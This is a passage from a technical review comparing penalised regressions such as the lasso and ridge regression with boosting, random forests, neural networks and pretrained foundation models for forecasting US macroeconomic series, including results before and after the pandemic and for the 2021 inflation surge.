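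In Smeekes and Wijler's 2018 forecasts from FRED-MD, penalised regressions were competitive with factor models. The ranking of the methods changed with the variable being forecast, so the best method for one series was not reliably the best for another.

### Quarterly forecasts before and after the pandemic

The most detailed recent comparison is Goulet Coulombe's test of LGB+, a form of boosting. Boosting builds a forecast from many small corrections, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Ordinary boosting uses small decision trees for these corrections. At each step, LGB+ fits both a tree and a regression on a single predictor, then uses whichever does better on observations held out of that step.

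The benchmark is an autoregression with four lags. The lasso's other competitors include a random forest, TabPFN (a foundation model pretrained on artificial data tables) and the median forecast from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Of the methods tested, ridge regression is the closest to the lasso. The models use an expanding window and are re-estimated every two years. Entering 37 slowly published series one quarter late accounts for publication delays but not data revisions.

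The table shows relative RMSPEs for the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019.

| Target, quarters ahead | Ridge regression | Random forest | LGB+ | TabPFN | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GDP growth, 4 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Unemployment, 1 | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| Unemployment, 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
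| Inflation, 1 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Inflation, 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| Housing starts, 1 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Housing starts, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

The newer methods were clearly better than ridge regression for unemployment, and somewhat better for inflation in most cases. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, the results in all five columns are almost the same.

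For housing starts, none of the ten methods in the full comparison beat the autoregression by more than 3% at any horizon. For industrial production one quarter ahead, the only method to beat it by more than 1% was a version of LGB+ that alternates between trees and regressions on a fixed schedule (ratio 0.88). Ridge regression had a ratio of 1.12 and the professional forecasters had a ratio of 1.21.

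#### Crisis quarters and calm ones

This period contains the 2008 recession, so a few quarters could account for the gains. Large misses affect the mean absolute error less than the RMSPE, so comparing the two gives a rough check. For industrial production, the alternating version's ratio was 0.88 in RMSPE but 0.97 in mean absolute error, so most of its advantage came from a few large errors, probably those of the recession.

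For GDP growth one quarter ahead, LGB+ had ratios of 0.91 in RMSPE and 0.98 in mean absolute error. Ridge regression had ratios of 0.91 and 0.88, and its mean absolute error was the lowest of any method. So ridge regression's gain was spread over ordinary quarters, while LGB+'s gain came mainly from exceptional ones. The random forest's gain on unemployment was also steady, with ratios of 0.86 and 0.74.

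The next table gives relative RMSPEs after the pandemic. The test period starts in 2022 for GDP and unemployment and in 2021 for inflation and housing starts, and it ends in the first quarter of 2025 for all four.

| Target, quarters ahead | Ridge regression | Random forest | LGB+ | TabPFN | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| GDP growth, 4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
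| Unemployment, 1 | 1.14 | 1.43 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| Unemployment, 4 | 0.59 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.08 | 0.49 |
| Inflation, 1 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.59 |
| Inflation, 4 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Housing starts, 1 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| Housing starts, 4 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

Much of the earlier ranking reversed. LGB+ had given the best unemployment forecast one quarter ahead, but its forecast was now 39% worse than the autoregression's. According to Goulet Coulombe, series that had reliably fallen before past recessions, such as the output of nondurable materials, fell again after interest rates rose in 2022, and the models predicted a recession that did not come. In the test, only the professional forecasters avoided this mistake, but their error for inflation one quarter ahead was 59% larger than the autoregression's.

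Ridge regression was among the safer choices for real activity after the pandemic but one of the worst for inflation. Kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear version, had the lowest inflation errors at every horizon after 2021 (ratios of 0.94, 0.70 and 0.76 at one, two and four quarters). But its error for unemployment one quarter ahead was more than three times the autoregression's.

These later figures come from only 13 quarters for GDP and unemployment and 17 for the others. Even the professional forecasters' ratio of 0.49 has a Diebold–Mariano statistic of 1.28. Across these four targets, three horizons and both periods, ridge regression beat the autoregression in 13 of 24 comparisons, and its statistic never exceeded 1.5 in absolute value. The tests give no firm evidence that penalized linear regression on a large quarterly dataset forecasts better than an autoregression with four lags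 of the target. The monthly gains on unemployment described earlier, in the United States and the euro area, came from predictor lists that kept variables in levels.

### Neural networks and the risk of rising unemployment

Chi and colleagues compared penalised linear models with neural networks for forecasting monthly changes in US unemployment, using 130 predictors. They forecast quantiles as well as the centre of the distribution. The change should exceed the 95% quantile in only one month in 20, so this quantile measures the risk of a sharp rise. They scored forecasts of it with a loss that penalises a forecast that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

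Both kinds of model had a ridge penalty. Chi and colleagues measured the complexity of both by how much the fitted forecasts vary within the early sample, on a scale from zero (a constant forecast) to one (no shrinkage). The table shows losses for 2000–2024 compared with a benchmark that always forecasts the quantile of past data.

| Model | Median, complexity 0.2 | Median, no shrinkage | 95% quantile, complexity 0.2 | 95% quantile, no shrinkage |
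|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −7% | +13% | −28% | +28% |
| Neural network | −6% | +50% | −29% | +30% |

Shrinkage determined whether a forecast was useful or harmful, while nonlinearity added almost nothing. The linear model's gain was only 1.6 standard errors for the median, but 2.2 for the 95% quantile. Large datasets may therefore be more useful for warning of a sharp rise than for predicting an ordinary month.

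The same results show how tuning on the test data can exaggerate a model's accuracy. For the 95% quantile, the network that did best on 1980–1999 had a complexity of 0.1 and reduced the loss on the later data by 17%. Choosing the complexity on the later data would have raised that reduction to 29%. The linear model chosen on the early data reduced the loss by 28%, so the simpler model did better here when both were tuned without the later data.

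The benchmark is weak because it ignores even the latest change in unemployment. The data are also fully revised. The test therefore shows that the predictors contain information about unemployment, but not that they would improve an autoregression.

The 2022 study of machine learning found nonlinearity much more valuable than Chi and colleagues did, especially in periods of stress. The two results need not conflict, because its gains came largely from methods such as random forests and kernels, while Chi and colleagues used small neural networks with at most two hidden layers of eight units.

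Chi and colleagues also show that after the pandemic began, forecasts from a model fitted with squared errors became erratic, while those from a model fitted with absolute errors stayed plausible. April 2020 can dominate a comparison based on squared errors. In a 300-month test of the random walk, if the other errors were as small as before 2020, that month would make up about 94% of the sum of squared errors but only 22% of the sum of absolute errors. The lasso normally minimises squared errors, so a forecaster who fits it to data that include 2020 needs either to exclude the most extreme months, as Goulet Coulombe does, or to change the loss.

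### The inflation surge of 2021

US consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93% in 2021. Stevanović reconstructed what a forecaster could have predicted from the January 2021 edition of FRED-MD, which has data up to December 2020. Five methods used the full dataset: the lasso, ridge regression, the elastic net, a random forest and a neural network. The table averages their forecasts, so it does not show the lasso's forecasts separately. The last column is calculated from the published monthly forecasts.

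| Forecast | Average for 2021 (%) | RMSPE over the 12 months (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA model fitted to 1960–2020 | 3.52 | 4.3 |
| Average of the five methods with many predictors | 3.00 | 4.9 |
| ARMA model plus its errors from 1978–1979 | 6.83 | 3.3 |
| ARMA model fitted to 1973–1980 | 6.19 | 2.4 |

The forecast using more than a hundred predictors was slightly less accurate than the one using past inflation alone. Shrinkage does not help in such a year, because a larger penalty moves the lasso's forecast toward average past inflation, which is 3.5% according to the ARMA estimates. To predict 7%, the lasso would have needed large coefficients on predictors that already pointed to high inflation, but most of its sample came from decades when inflation was low and stable.

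Updating the models helped only a little. From the May 2021 edition onwards, the methods with many predictors raised their forecasts for the next few months but still projected a rapid return towards the old rate. Professional forecasters were also slow to adjust. Their median forecast for the year rose from 2.48% in February to 5.09% by August.

The two forecasts based on the 1970s did much better. Stevanović argues that the other forecasts failed because of their sample, not the type of model, and that strained supply chains and rising oil prices already resembled the 1970s in December 2020. However, the 6.83% average makes the method look more accurate than it was, because its large monthly errors happened to cancel over the year. The version fitted to 1973–1980 had a lower average but was more accurate month by month.

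The main concern is hindsight, because someone who knows that inflation rose can easily choose an earlier period when it also rose. Stevanović reports having used the 1970s comparison in May 2021, which is partly reassuring, and found that 34 of 56 possible windows gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. But a forecaster who used the 1970s comparison whenever oil prices rose would sometimes predict a surge that never came, and a test on one year cannot measure how much those false alarms would reduce accuracy.

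### Pretrained models on data as first published

Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST to avoid the leaks in foundation models. It has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, which they regard as the strongest existing model of this kind. They trained it in two stages:

1. They trained the network on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, jumps and outliers. It saw no real data, so it could not memorise any outcomes.
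2. For each monthly edition of FRED-MD, they estimated factor models, Bayesian vector autoregressions and simple autoregressions on the data published by then. They simulated new series from these models, added resampled blocks of the published data, and continued training on the result.

The second stage takes nine minutes, so a forecaster can repeat it every month. Simulation turns a sample of a few hundred months into 2,100 artificial datasets without using any later revisions.

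On data as first published, MACROCAST beat a one-lag autoregression for roughly 80% of series-horizon combinations, and for 86% of series at the one-month horizon. It matched or beat Chronos-2 and outperformed a dynamic factor model and a Bayesian vector autoregression. The Bayesian vector autoregression is the closest of these to a penalised regression, since Chi and colleagues describe large models of this type as close relatives of ridge regression.

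This is the strongest recent evidence for a newer method, because the test is stricter than the others. But the 80% share counts MACROCAST's wins without measuring their size, and the wins are not independent because FRED-MD contains many closely related series. A one-lag autoregression is also a weak benchmark for a series such as inflation, where older values would improve the forecast.

Evidence on other foundation models is mixed. Chi and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which such models did not outperform linear factor models or large Bayesian vector autoregressions. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian vector autoregression on average, most clearly in crises. If test data leaked into a model's pretraining data, the leak would help most in crises, because earlier data would contain no sign of them. Leakage is less of a concern for TabPFN's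 good results for unemployment, since its developers pretrained it on artificial data.

### Whether the newer methods replace the lasso

None of these recent results compares a newer method directly with the lasso on the same target, so ridge regression has to serve as a proxy. That is reasonable for industrial production, where the two have forecast about equally well, but more doubtful for unemployment one quarter ahead. In Goulet Coulombe's test, LGB+ relied mainly on past unemployment, new benefit claims and bank lending conditions. The lasso can give most of the weight to a few strong predictors like these, so it might have done much better than ridge regression, which had a ratio of 1.04.

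LGB+ contains a procedure very close to the lasso. Each of its regression steps finds the predictor most correlated with the current errors and changes that predictor's coefficient slightly. Take the earlier example of two predictors with a correlation of 0.5, whose covariances with the target are 0.8 and 0.6. If each step changes the coefficient by a tenth of the predictor's covariance with the errors, the first step raises the first coefficient to 0.08. The next few steps raise the same coefficient until it reaches about 0.4, where both predictors have the same covariance with the errors. After that, the steps alternate between the two predictors. The lasso's path passes through the same point, with coefficients of 0.4 and 0 at λ = 0.8. Stopping early has the same effect as a larger λ.

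These lasso-like steps account for much of the method's success before the pandemic. For unemployment one quarter ahead, boosted trees alone had a ratio of 0.86, and adding the regression steps lowered it to 0.67. Trees need many splits to approximate a straight line, which is inefficient with about 200 quarters of data. The linear part also failed in some of the later forecasts. Building permits were the most important predictor of housing starts before 2020, mostly through the regression steps, but including permits made the forecast worse after the pandemic.
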